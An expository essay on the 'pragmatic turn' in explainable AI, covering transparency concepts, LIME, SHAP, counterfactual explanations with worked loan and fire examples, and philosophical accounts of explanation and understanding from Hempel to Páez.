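# The pragmatic turn in explainable AI: from transparent models to explanations that serve their users

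## What did explainable AI first mean by transparency?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is research that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. It began in the 1980s and 1990s with work on expert systems, programs that applied rules written by human specialists, and became prominent again around 2016, after machine learning had replaced hand-written rules. At first, researchers mostly asked which properties make a model transparent, or which calculation best summarises its behaviour. From about 2017, a growing number asked what a given person needs to understand about a system, and for what purpose. The philosopher Andrés Páez named this change the pragmatic turn in 2019.

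### Opaque models and the reasons for explaining them

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) reproduces a rule from MYCIN, an early medical expert system: if a bacterium is round and gram-negative (the result of a staining test), there is evidence of strength 0.8 that it belongs to the genus Neisseria. A doctor can see the reasoning behind this conclusion by reading the rule.

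A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, which a training algorithm tunes until the outputs fit a set of examples. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network, a model made of layers of simple connected units, to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. Even this network had 941 weights, and a student could learn very little from a list of them about why their predicted grade was low. Image-recognition networks have millions of weights. Researchers call such models opaque, or black boxes.

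Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) argued in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* that explanations are needed when the people who set a problem cannot state it completely. A bank, for instance, may want fair lending decisions without being able to write down everything that fairness requires. Opacity alone is no reason to demand an explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim pointed out that nobody needs one from a machine that sorts letters by postal code, because its mistakes do little harm or long use has shown that it works.

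Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, had reached a similar diagnosis by reviewing why other papers wanted interpretable models. He found five reasons: trust, the discovery of causes, transfer to new conditions, information for human decision-makers, and fair and ethical decisions. In each case, the score that training optimises differs from what matters when the model is used. One of his examples is a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk. This matched the data because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have taken that care away from them, and a good accuracy score on past records would not have revealed the problem.

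Trust, one of the aims of transparency, can also mean different things. If it means confidence that a model will perform well, sufficient accuracy justifies it and an explanation adds nothing. If it means that a doctor feels at ease with the model, an explanation may put the doctor at ease whether or not the model is reliable.

### Lipton's three senses of transparency

Lipton divided the existing proposals into transparency, which concerns how a model works, and post-hoc explanation, which covers whatever else people can learn from a trained model. He distinguished three senses of transparency, according to whether a person can follow the whole model, its parts, or the algorithm that trained it.

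*Simulatability* applies to the whole model. It requires that a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. A person could do this for a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, if it had five inputs but not if it had five thousand. Lipton therefore argued that no family of models is interpretable by nature. A very large linear model, an unwieldy list of rules or a deep decision tree may be harder to follow than a compact neural network. He also noted that a prediction from a large model can take little work to follow. A decision tree may have a huge number of branches, but each case passes through only a few, so a person could check any one decision without understanding the whole tree.

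*Decomposability* requires every part of a model, whether input, parameter or calculation, to have an intuitive meaning. One branching point of a decision tree might stand for "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". This rules out models with obscure inputs, such as elaborate combinations that an engineer has built from the raw data. Lipton also warned against reading too much into a part that looks meaningful. For example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also accounts for old age, infancy and weak immunity.

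*Algorithmic transparency* applies to the learning algorithm. For linear models, mathematicians can prove that training will reach a unique solution, even on data nobody has seen yet. Deep neural networks, which have many layers, worked well in practice but had no comparable guarantee.

Whether the common claim that linear models are more interpretable than deep networks is true depends on which of these senses is meant. Linear models are more algorithmically transparent. But to match a deep network's accuracy, they often need heavily processed inputs, which make them no longer decomposable, and with enough inputs they are no longer simulatable either. Lipton concluded that anyone who calls a model interpretable should first define the term.

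Later reviews kept Lipton's three terms but used them differently. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) nests them, so that a simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. Lipton's descriptions do not imply this, because a person could work through a tiny neural network by hand without knowing what any of its weights stands for. Lipton used algorithmic transparency to mean understanding the procedure that trains the model, but *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) uses it to mean understanding the procedure that turns an input into an output. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) also uses this later meaning and cites Lipton for it.

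### Explaining a model after training

A post-hoc explanation leaves the model as it is and adds an account of its outputs, usually by a separate method. The account may be a sentence, a picture, a set of similar past cases, or a description of how the model behaves around one input. Lipton observed that humans are interpretable only in this sense, since the way people decide may differ from the way they explain their decisions. The approach was attractive because it let engineers keep their most accurate model, but Lipton also warned that they might produce plausible but misleading accounts. The methods below appeared between 2013 and 2017 and shaped the later debate.

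Saliency maps came out of image recognition. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, worked with a network that gives a photograph a score for each of 1,000 classes. For one photograph $I_0$ and one class $c$ they computed the derivative of the score with respect to the image,

$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0},$$

which measures how much the score would move if each pixel changed very slightly. They then drew the size of the derivative at each pixel as a map. The justification comes from the linear case, where the size of a pixel's weight shows its importance; near a given image, the derivative supplies the closest linear approximation to the network's score. The maps lit up the recognised object well enough for Simonyan and colleagues to enter them in an object-location contest, although the network had never learnt from marked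 locations. Lipton's caution was that the approximation holds only locally, so that a change to a single pixel may produce a very different map.

Other methods rely on a surrogate model, a simpler model built to approximate the opaque one. Researchers in the 1990s had already approximated entire networks with rules or decision trees. LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, approximates the model only in the neighbourhood of one case, and works with any classifier. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, defined the explanation of an input $x$ as the simple model $g$ for which this total is lowest:

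$$\underbrace{L_x(f, g)}_{\text{local misfit}} + \underbrace{\Omega(g)}_{\text{complexity}}$$

Here $f$ is the opaque model, and $g$ is any member of a chosen family of simple models, such as linear ones. The first term measures how badly $g$ reproduces $f$ near $x$, with the closest inputs counting most, and the second penalizes $g$ for complexity. For a text, the procedure deletes words at random to make thousands of variants, records the opaque model's output on each, and gives the variants closest to the original the most weight. It then fits a linear model that may use only a fixed number of words, and the model's weights for those words are the explanation.

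Ribeiro and colleagues tried this on a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism and labelled 94% of unseen posts correctly. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier had learned to use words in the message headers that only happened to correlate with the class, which could not be seen from its accuracy.

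LIME's word weights are a feature attribution, a score for each input feature that is meant to show how much it contributed to an output. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, set out to find the best-founded scores of this kind and took them from game theory, where the Shapley value divides the proceeds of a joint venture among its members. In their method, SHAP, the features are the members and the model's output is the proceeds. Let $F$ be the set of all features and $v(S)$ the output when only the features in $S$ are known. The score of feature $i$ is

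$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The score for feature $i$ is the change in the model's output when that feature is revealed, averaged over every possible order of revealing the features one at a time. Lundberg and Lee proved that, within a broad class of additive scores that also includes LIME's, only this formula has all three of these properties: the scores add up to the output being explained; a missing feature gets zero; and a feature's score does not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before.

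A model usually cannot run with an input missing, so the formula needs a stand-in for the missing value. SHAP averages over the data. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, showed that several such averages break down into simpler calculations, each using one reference case to supply the missing values. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, call the version with one reference case Baseline Shapley. The scores depend on the stand-in, and *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that tabular data rarely has a neutral one.

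Wachter and colleagues proposed something different in kind. A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to differ in the input for the output to change. Their example tells a refused applicant that an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000 would have secured the loan. They wanted explanations to help the person on the receiving end to understand a decision, contest it, or get a better result next time, and they doubted that local surrogates such as LIME's would mean much to a layperson. To find a counterfactual $x'$ for an input $x$ and a desired output $y'$, they solve

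$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda}\; \lambda\,\bigl(f(x') - y'\bigr)^2 + d(x, x').$$

The squared term pulls the output towards the desired one, the weight $\lambda$ rises until the output is close enough, and the distance $d$ keeps the new input near the old. The result depends heavily on how distance is measured. In the law-school example, plain squared distance suggested that a student with a grade average of 2.7 could have reached the average prediction with a grade average of 8.4. When Wachter and colleagues scaled each input by its usual spread, the suggestion became a grade average of 2.9 and a much better exam score. For Black students, the counterfactuals also changed race to white, which showed that the network's predictions depended on race.

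### A refused loan, explained twice

Attributions and counterfactuals give different information, as an invented case shows. A lender approves an application if income is at least 40 and debt is at most 10, both in thousands. An applicant with an income of 35 and a debt of 12 is refused. The rule is simple enough to apply in one's head, but the applicant has not seen it.

The Shapley calculation counts approval as 1 and refusal as 0, and its reference case is an approved customer with an income of 50 and a debt of 5. The table lists every combination of the two people's incomes and debts. The last column is for a second, more lenient lender, who approves anyone who meets at least one of the two conditions.

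| Income | Debt | Lender requiring both | Lender requiring either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (reference) | 5 (reference) | 1 | 1 |
| 35 (applicant) | 5 (reference) | 0 | 1 |
| 50 (reference) | 12 (applicant) | 0 | 1 |
| 35 (applicant) | 12 (applicant) | 0 | 0 |

For the lender who requires both, the calculation starts from the reference customer, who is approved (an output of 1). Replacing that customer's income with the applicant's lowers the output to 0, and replacing the debt then changes nothing, so income scores −1 and debt scores 0. In the opposite order, debt scores −1 and income scores 0. Each feature therefore averages −1/2 over the two orders. The two averages add up to −1, the difference between the applicant's output of 0 and the reference customer's output of 1.

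The applicant would still be rejected with an income of 40 and a debt of 12, or with an income of 35 and a debt of 10. These scores might mislead them into thinking that fixing either problem alone would get them halfway to approval. The nearest approved application has an income of 40 and a debt of 10, and the counterfactual explanation includes both changes.

With the lenient lender, if the income is added first, the output stays at 1, then falls to 0 when the debt is added. If the debt is added first, the output falls when the income is added. Each feature again scores −1/2, but here the applicant needs to fix only one of them, and it can be either. The two lenders produce identical attributions but call for different advice, so nobody could work out the advice from the attributions.

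Averaging over the data, as SHAP does, would not help. Any application with either of this applicant's figures fails the stricter rule, so each feature would score minus half the lender's approval rate, or −0.3 if the lender approves 60% of applicants. A derivative, as used in saliency maps, would be zero for both features, because a very small change in income or debt would not change the decision.

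*Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Mahajan, Tan and Sharma, 2020) describes this difference in terms of sufficiency and necessity. A feature value is sufficient for an output if the output stays the same whatever the other features do. It is necessary, in the simplest sense, if changing it alone would change the output. The applicant's income is sufficient but not necessary for the refusal under the stricter rule, and necessary but not sufficient under the lenient one, yet its Shapley score is −1/2 in both cases. The paper also reports that, on real data about income and credit, the features LIME and SHAP ranked highest were often neither necessary nor sufficient. For a model that predicted hospital admission from more than 200 features, the top-ranked features depended on the method: LIME put the patient's main complaint first, SHAP put demographic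 facts first, and a counterfactual method put the triage measurements first.

Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020) argue in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* that an applicant refused a loan cannot learn from the weights on income and loan amount whether to change one, the other or both. They define an explanation as a set of inputs where changing all of them changes the decision but changing only some of them does not. For the stricter lender, that set is income and debt together. They add that a decision often depends on more than a prediction. A bank may lend to someone who is fairly likely to default if the interest rate is high enough, so scores that explain the predicted default leave part of the decision unexplained.

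The attribution can still be correct. It divides a difference in output among the features, which is useful to a developer who wants to know whether a model uses debt at all. But an applicant who plans to reapply needs the counterfactual. Neither formula includes any information about who will read the result.

### The complaints that opened the turn

By 2017 researchers had many methods but no agreed account of what they were for. Lipton had complained that interpretability "holds no agreed upon meaning", even though conference papers used the word as if it were a mathematical term. Doshi-Velez and Kim defined it as the ability to explain or present something in understandable terms to a human, and found little consensus on how to measure it. They described two approaches, both of which they thought relied on "you'll know it when you see it". Some researchers inferred that a system was interpretable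 because it was useful in an application. Others first declared a class of models interpretable, then improved an algorithm within that class.

This kind of confusion continued after that period. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) cites a 2017 House of Lords review in which expert witnesses sometimes used "transparency", "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably, and reports that the definition was still in dispute. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) criticises review papers for blurring the distinction between explaining a black box and designing a model that needs no such explanation.

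The other complaint was about who was doing the defining, so a clearer definition alone would not have resolved it. *Explainable AI: Beware of Inmates Running the Asylum* (Miller, Howe and Sonenberg, 2017) takes its subtitle from a book by the software designer Alan Cooper, who argued that programs are hard to use because programmers design them for themselves. Miller and colleagues thought that most AI researchers were likewise "building explanatory agents for ourselves, rather than for the intended users". The experts who understand a model best are poorly placed to judge which explanations will make sense to other people.

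Miller and colleagues backed this with a quick survey of the reading list for a 2017 workshop on explainable AI. Of the 17 papers they judged to be on topic, 11 cited no social science research on how people explain things, and only one had derived its algorithm from such research. Fourteen of the papers had something to evaluate, and four of those used data from studies of human behaviour. The sample is small, and they called it only illustrative, but the workshop's community had compiled the list, so they could not have picked the papers to suit their case.

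The complaint applied less to Ribeiro and colleagues, who had tested LIME on people and had written that interpretability depends on the audience. A specialist may be able to read a small Bayesian network, a diagram of probabilities, where a layperson would prefer a few weighted features. LIME itself allowed for this only through a cap on the number of features, which they kept constant in their experiments but thought might be adjusted to what a user can handle. Miller and colleagues praised these experiments, though the LIME paper had scored zero for its use of social science. They thought few teams could work out for themselves how people judge explanations. They urged the rest to start from what philosophy, psychology and cognitive science had already established, and eventually to test their explanations on people.

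## Why does a good explanation depend on who asks?

Philosophers of science disagreed for decades about whether the quality of an explanation depends on who asks for it. Carl Hempel, who published one of the first formal theories of explanation with Paul Oppenheim in 1948, thought it did not. Bas van Fraassen argued in 1980 that without a context nobody can tell what needs explaining.

### Hempel and van Fraassen on context

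Hempel held that a scientific explanation is an argument. Its premises are general laws and the conditions of the particular case, and its conclusion is the fact being explained. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, illustrate this with a flagpole. The flagpole's height, the angle of the sun and the laws of trigonometry together imply the length of its shadow. On this view, an explanation is good for everybody if its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them.

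In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), Hempel acknowledged that people also speak of explaining the rules of a contest, the meaning of a cuneiform inscription or how to bake a Sacher torte, but he said that his theory did not cover these uses. He also kept his theory separate from the question of who understands what. Páez writes in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that Hempel and his successor Wesley Salmon saw understanding as a psychological by-product of explanation, which philosophers could leave to psychologists.

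The flagpole example also posed a problem for Hempel, because the same law lets anyone calculate the pole's height from its shadow, even though the shadow does not explain the height. Many philosophers responded by requiring explanations to cite causes. Van Fraassen (1980) objected more fundamentally that an explanation is an answer to a why-question, and that people can ask different why-questions in the same words.

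On Bas van Fraassen's analysis, a why-question has a topic, a contrast class and a relevance relation. The topic is the fact to be explained, and the contrast class contains that fact and the alternatives that did not happen. Someone who asks why Adam ate the apple may want to know why Adam ate it rather than someone else, or why he ate the apple rather than something else. The relevance relation determines what kind of consideration counts as an answer.

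"Why was I refused?" is just as ambiguous, because the same refusal needs a different explanation depending on whom the applicant has in mind as a comparison. The lenient lender from the earlier example approves anyone with an income of at least 40 or a debt of at most 10, so it refuses an applicant with an income of 35 and a debt of 12. It approves the applicant's sister, who has the same income but a debt of only 8, and a colleague, who has the same debt but an income of 45. If the applicant means "Why me rather than my sister?", the answer is the debt. If the applicant means "Why me rather than my colleague?", the answer is the income.

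The relevance relation can vary even when the comparison with the sister stays fixed. An applicant who wants to check that the lender followed its own rule needs to hear that the debt is over the limit of 10. An applicant who thought the debt was lower might be better served by hearing that they bought a car on credit in March. Someone who doubts that the rule is fair will want to know why the lender considers debt at all.

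### What people ask for and how they answer

Van Fraassen argued from examples. For *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a review published in a journal in 2019, Miller (2017) surveyed more than 250 publications and collected what psychologists and other social scientists had found about everyday explanation.

One of Miller's main findings is that people ask contrastive questions. They want to know why one thing happened rather than another, usually because they expected the other. Miller calls what happened the fact and the alternative the foil, terms he takes from the philosopher Peter Lipton. "Because she was hot" is a good answer to why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving it closed, but not to why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, since the heat would explain either.

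A foil also makes the explainer's job easier. Miller imagines a program that classifies arthropods by their legs, eyes, wings and stingers. To explain why it labelled an animal a beetle rather than a spider, the program only has to point out that the animal has six legs and spiders have eight. That explanation would not help a user who expected a fly, which also has six legs. In Miller's table, beetles and flies differ only in the number of eyes. Without a foil, the program would have to go through every feature. By naming a foil, users also show which part of the program's behaviour they do not understand.

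Researchers disagree about whether every why-question has a foil. *Explanation's Many Contrasts* argues that even "Why did Adam eat the apple?" can be rephrased as a contrast without changing its meaning. Miller reports that Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber disagree. They think people sometimes ask out of curiosity about how a fact fits into the world, and then want an unbroken chain of causes. The more pressing problem for a software designer is that users often leave the foil unsaid. Reading "Why P?" as "Why P rather than not P?" does not solve this, because Lipton showed that a full answer would then have to list all the causes of P. Miller suggests asking the user for the foil, or guessing it from what would normally have happened or even from the user's gaze and gestures.

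People also explain an event by picking one or two of its causes. The causes of any event go back to the Big Bang, yet most adults can explain to a child why a bouncing ball eventually stops. Psychologists have found regular biases in how people pick these causes. Miller concludes that a program that displays the whole chain of causes behind its output has not yet explained it, since most laypeople could not interpret the chain. Statistics alone do not satisfy people, so a refused applicant who hears that most people with such debts default will still want to know why they do.

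People explain in conversation, and fit what they say to what they think the other person believes. In a dialogue that Miller made up, a user asks a program that classifies arthropods how it knows that the animal in an image has eight legs, and the program highlights the legs. The user objects that an octopus has eight legs too, and the program replies that it only classifies arthropods. To hold such a conversation, a program would need a record of what it has already told the user and what the user has probably worked out from it.

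Most of this evidence comes from people explaining human behaviour and everyday events to each other. To apply it to AI, Miller relies on Maartje de Graaf and Bertram Malle's argument that people attribute human traits to artificial agents and will therefore expect the same kind of explanation from them. More direct support comes from Brian Lim and Anind Dey's user studies of applications that respond to their surroundings, in which participants often asked "Why not...?"

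### Contrastive and counterfactual explanations

Researchers in explainable AI often use "contrastive explanation" to mean a counterfactual, but Páez objects that the two are very different. A contrastive explanation answers "Why p rather than q?" with facts about what happened, while a counterfactual answers "What changes would have brought about q instead of p?" with a hypothetical statement, which Páez does not count as an explanation.

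The lenient lender example shows how contrastive and counterfactual explanations can differ. The contrastive answer to "Why me rather than my sister?" cites two facts, that the applicant has a debt of 12 and the sister has a debt of 8. The counterfactual answers are hypothetical. The lender would have approved the applicant with a debt of 10, or with an income of 40. An applicant who is about to get a pay rise would find the answer about income more useful, although income has nothing to do with the difference from the sister.

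Some psychologists add to the confusion by using the word "counterfactual" for the foil. Miller distinguishes a foil, which is an imagined different outcome, from a counterfactual in theories of causation, which is an imagined case without the cause, in which the outcome would not have occurred.

Contrastive and counterfactual explanations are nevertheless more closely related than Páez's objection suggests. The applicant's debt explains the difference from the sister's result only because the lender would have approved the application if the debt had been lower. The philosophers James Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock hold that explaining an outcome means enabling people to answer questions about how it would have differed under other conditions. On this view, known as interventionism, a counterfactual provides part of what an explanation should.

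### A formal model of speaker and listener

Van Fraassen could say why an answer suits one question and not another, but he had no precise way to choose the best of several suitable answers. He proposed three criteria but didn't say how to weigh them. He also set no general limit on what counts as relevant, so critics objected that on his account anything could explain anything. In *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025) try to fill both gaps by combining interventionism with a mathematical theory of conversation.

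They limit relevance to causes. "F because X" is true only if X helped cause F. This rules out remarks that merely make a fact less surprising. If someone who knows little biology hears that a man takes birth control pills, they may be less surprised that he did not become pregnant, but the pills had nothing to do with it.

The listener in their model knows the fact but is unsure how it came about. He assigns a probability to each possible causal situation. When he hears an answer, he rules out the situations in which it would be false and scales up the probabilities of the rest. He can learn more than the answer states. If Bob asks Alice why she is tanned and she says that she was in Rome, he can infer that it was sunny there, because otherwise being there could not have caused the tan.

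The speaker knows the true situation and wants to help. The listener has a choice to make, and each option has a payoff that depends on the situation. The speaker works out what he would do after each possible answer. She then picks the answer that leads to the best payoff, minus the effort of saying and understanding it. The model then adds a more sophisticated listener, who knows that she chooses in this way and can therefore also learn from what she leaves out. The quality of an answer $m$ in the true situation $w$ is

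$$\text{Goodness}(m, w) = \sum_a \pi_L(a \mid m)\,R(a, w) - \sum_a \pi_{\text{Prior}}(a)\,R(a, w).$$

$R(a, w)$ is the payoff of action $a$. $\pi_L$ and $\pi_{\text{Prior}}$ are the probabilities that the listener takes this action with and without hearing the answer. An explanation is therefore good to the extent that it improves what the listener does. It scores zero if it makes no difference and below zero if it makes the listener's choices worse.

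In the main example, a thatched house has burned down during a drought. Bob knows about the thatch and the drought but not which of them causes fires. His own roof is thatched, and he wonders whether to replace it. The table shows the four possibilities, which he thinks are equally likely. The payoffs are slightly changed from the original.

| What it takes to start a fire | Bob keeps his thatch | Bob replaces it |
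|---|---|---|
| Thatch alone | −1 | 0 |
| Drought alone | 4 | 0 |
| Thatch and drought together (the truth) | −1 | 0 |
| Either thatch or drought | −1 | 0 |

Before he hears anything, Bob expects (−1 + 4 − 1 − 1)/4 = 1/4 from keeping the thatch, so he keeps it. Alice can truthfully say "because the roof was thatched" or "because there was a drought". Each answer rules out one possibility, so they are equally informative. If she cites the thatch, only possibilities with a value of −1 remain, so Bob replaces his roof. If she cites the drought, he expects (4 − 1 − 1)/3 = 2/3 from keeping the thatch, so he wrongly keeps it.

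Alice can foresee this, so she would mention the drought only if the thatch were harmless. If Bob knows how she chooses, he would take "because there was a drought" to mean that his roof is safe, which is false even though the answer is true. The formula scores the thatch answer 0 − (−1) = 1 and the drought answer −1 − (−1) = 0.

Harding and colleagues use a payoff of 1 where the table has 4. With a payoff of 1, a Bob who always picks the best option would replace the roof before hearing any explanation, and neither answer would change his mind. Their result that the thatch answer is better therefore holds only if Bob sometimes chooses badly, an assumption that is unnecessary with a payoff of 4.

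### Which virtues follow from the model

If Bob instead wanted to know whether to move away from the drought, and the payoffs were reversed to match, the drought answer would score 1 and the thatch answer 0. Harding and colleagues apply the same reasoning to an example from the philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson. A physician attributes a death in a road accident to multiple haemorrhage, a barrister to the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder to a faulty brake block, and a town planner to the tall shrubs at the turning. Van Fraassen took this to show that the relevance relation differs between contexts. Harding and colleagues reply that all four cite parts of the same causal story, and that each picks the part their usual audience can act on. If the physician had witnessed the accident and a court asked whether the driver was distracted, the victim's injuries would be the wrong thing to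 cite.

In the model, explanations also tend to be better when they cite causes that the listener does not already know. If Bob already knew that drought contributes to fires, hearing it again would not change what he does, but hearing about the thatch would. An earlier definition by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl made novelty a strict requirement. In a shorter version of their paper, *Toward a Formal Pragmatics of Explanation*, Harding and colleagues use the fire as a counterexample, since "it had a thatched roof" is a good answer even though Bob already knows that the roof was thatched. Bob can also learn from an answer that cites something he already knows to be a cause. Suppose he is late to meet Charlie, knows that Charlie is annoyed about it, and wonders whether Charlie is also cross about a forgotten birthday. If Alice says "because you were late", Bob can infer that the birthday is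 not the problem.

A shorter explanation is better when extra detail would not change the listener's choice. Telling Bob about both the thatch and the drought takes more effort than mentioning only the thatch, and is no more useful to him. Similar reasoning determines how specific an explanation should be. If a pigeon pecks at anything red, "because the target is scarlet" is true of a scarlet target, but a listener would infer that the bird ignores crimson ones.

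Often the speaker does not know what the listener will do with the answer. The model then assumes that the listener wants to be able to change the outcome, and scores each cause by how often changing it would do so. Suppose 60% of summers have a drought and 10% of houses have thatched roofs. If a fire needs both, changing the roof makes a difference in 60% of cases and changing the weather in only 10%, so the speaker should cite the roof, the rarer cause. If either is enough, changing the roof makes a difference only in the 40% of cases without drought, and changing the weather in the 90% without thatch, so the speaker should cite the drought, the more common cause.

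This matches the results of several psychology experiments since 2015. People tend to cite the unusual cause when an event needed both of its two causes, and the usual one when either would have been enough. In an experiment by Lara Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg, people also inferred from the cause a speaker cited whether both had been necessary. Van Fraassen's criteria fit these findings less well, since one of them always favors the more probable cause.

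But Harding and colleagues ran no experiment for the paper and did not fit the model to data. They show only that it predicts the direction of these preferences, not their size. Icard and Gerstenberg had already helped discover the pattern, so the prediction was not new. The examples do show that a single measure of usefulness can produce several virtues that other theories list separately, but they don't show whether people actually reason this way when they explain things.

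### What changes when the fact is a network's output

The speaker in this model already knows the causes and can describe them in terms the listener shares. Explaining a neural network is harder. Engineers can read every weight and rerun the network on any input, so they can find out how a different input would have changed the output. But a weight has no meaning on its own, so an engineer can't offer it as a reason. Schuster and Boge point out that the most faithful explanation of a network would be a complete description of it, which nobody could understand. Any simpler account leaves something out, and there is usually no known correct explanation to compare it with.

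Harding and colleagues also assume that speaker and listener think in terms of the same variables, though they note that explanations are often most useful when they introduce new ones. This is a serious gap for explaining neural networks, because what a network has learned may not correspond to any concept its users have. Their model can help to choose between true answers that someone has already found, but it offers no method for finding them. The formula also does not require an answer to be true, so a false one that led Bob to replace his roof would score as well as a true one.

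It may also be unclear which fact the user wants explained. Schuster and Boge distinguish explanations of a network's workings from explanations of the patterns in its data. A refused loan applicant may be asking why the network gave them a low score, or why people like them tend to default. They may also be asking why the bank relies on the network, which no analysis of the network could answer.

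## Why make understanding the goal?

In Harding and colleagues' model, the speaker already has true answers to choose from. Páez doubted that anyone could find such answers for an opaque AI model, and in the 2019 paper that named the pragmatic turn, he proposed making understanding the goal instead. He wanted researchers to work out first what it means for a person to understand a model or one of its decisions, because until they do, they cannot tell whether an explanation has worked.

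Making understanding the goal reverses the usual order, in which explanation comes first. Salmon held that understanding results from scientific explanations, and the philosopher Kareem Khalifa argued that a theory of explanation already captures everything philosophically relevant about understanding. If they were right, researchers in explainable AI would need only a good theory of explanation, and understanding would follow.

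### Three reasons for the change

Páez made understanding the goal partly because he thought it does not require truth, a view other philosophers dispute. Philosophers usually require a scientific explanation to be true, and Páez argued that nobody can meet this condition when explaining a particular decision of an opaque model.

Audiences also differ in what they know and want. A physics student can hope to become an expert and master the field's best explanations, but nobody expects a doctor or parole officer who uses a black-box model to become a computer scientist. An explanation that satisfies the model's developers may therefore never be useful to the doctor or parole officer.

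The last reason concerns trust. Ribeiro and colleagues, among others, had treated an explanation of a decision as necessary for trusting it. Páez pointed out that even a clear explanation of a very accurate model may not be enough for someone to trust its output. Trusting an output means deciding to act on it, and that decision also depends on a person's goals, resources and aversion to risk.

Suppose a model is right 95% of the time, and a user gains 1 unit by acting on a correct output. If the user loses 10 units by acting on a wrong output, relying on the model yields an average gain of 0.95 − 0.50 = 0.45 units per output. If the user loses 30 units instead, it yields an average loss of 1.50 − 0.95 = 0.55 units. Two users with the same information about the model can therefore differ in whether they have reason to rely on it. Páez left open whether such calculations fully capture trust.

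The point about trust is a good reason to consider users' circumstances, but a weaker reason to replace explanation with understanding as the goal. The user in Páez's own example has the best possible understanding of the system and still may not trust it.

Although Páez called the turn "pragmatic", he rejected the best-known pragmatic theories of explanation, van Fraassen's and Peter Achinstein's. Achinstein analysed explaining as something a speaker does to make a listener understand. In a footnote, Páez wrote that such theories lack "any sort of objectivity" and referred readers to his 2006 book for the argument. He wanted the audience to influence which aids to understanding a designer chooses, but not to determine whether it has really understood.

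### Understanding without explanations

Páez took several alternatives to explanation from Peter Lipton, the philosopher who supplied Miller's term "foil". Lipton had argued that people can understand things without hearing an explanation. An orrery, a mechanical model of the planets, can show someone why Mars sometimes seems to move backwards across the sky, even if they could not put the reason into words. People also learn how a machine works by moving a lever and watching what happens. Analogies can help, as when Darwin compared natural selection to the breeding of domestic animals. A logic textbook teaches rules through examples, and the student gradually learns to apply the rules to new cases.

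Páez uses a subway map to show how an inaccurate picture can help. The map changes the distances between stations and the positions of the tunnels, which makes it easier to read. But it must have the right lines, stations and intersections, or passengers will get lost. How accurate it needs to be depends on its use, since the same map would mislead someone who wanted to know whether two stations were within walking distance.

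Páez found counterparts to all of these in explainable AI. LIME manipulates the input. In 1999, Rich Caruana and colleagues proposed that a medical model show doctors the most similar cases from its training data, since doctors already reason from case studies. A surrogate model, which Páez calls an interpretative model, corresponds to the map. Researchers call all of these "explanations", but Páez objected that the word no longer has a definite meaning when it covers anything that helps people understand a model.

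Páez preferred surrogate models. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter had argued against concentrating on them because they are more like scientific models than like the explanations people give each other. Páez saw the resemblance to scientific models as an advantage, because scientists learn a great deal from simplified models. He set three conditions for a good surrogate: it should match the original model closely enough, its designers should say where it fails, and its intended users should be able to follow it.

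In 2019 there was little evidence about which surrogates people can follow. Páez cited an experiment by Huysmans and colleagues in which decision tables worked better than decision trees or rules, but all 51 participants were business students. He also noted that none of the methods in a large survey of the field came with a real test of how long people needed to understand the result.

The map comparison is less reassuring when nobody knows which features of the original matter. A mapmaker knows that passengers need the stations in the right order and can check the map against a list. The developer of a surrogate model can compare its outputs with the original's on any number of inputs, but has no list of which steps between input and output the surrogate must preserve.

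### Understanding a decision and understanding a model

Philosophers distinguish understanding why something happened from objectual understanding, a grasp of how the parts of a system depend on one another. In explainable AI, understanding-why seems to be the aim when someone asks about a single decision, and objectual understanding when someone asks how the whole model works. But Páez argued that understanding a decision is a local form of understanding the model.

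Páez's argument starts from the difference between knowing why and understanding why. Someone who has often heard that greenhouse gases are warming the planet knows why it is getting warmer, but they may have no idea what would happen to temperatures if all human activity stopped, or if a volcano erupted on the scale of Krakatoa. Páez held that a person who cannot answer such questions does not understand why the planet is warming. Answering them requires knowing something about the atmosphere as a system. Similarly, a person who understands a model's decision must be able to say what the model would have done in other cases, which requires knowing something about the model.

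Páez is right that understanding a decision takes some understanding of the model, but it may take very little. Suppose a deep decision tree is used to refuse an application, and the applicant sees only the path that led to the refusal. They can tell that any change that keeps them on this path would still lead to a refusal, but not what would happen if a change took them off it. To know that, they would have to see the neighbouring branches, but not the rest of the tree.

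This alone does not make understanding-why a form of objectual understanding, because many philosophers hold that understanding-why must be true in a way that objectual understanding need not be. Páez denied that difference too.

### Páez's case against functional understanding

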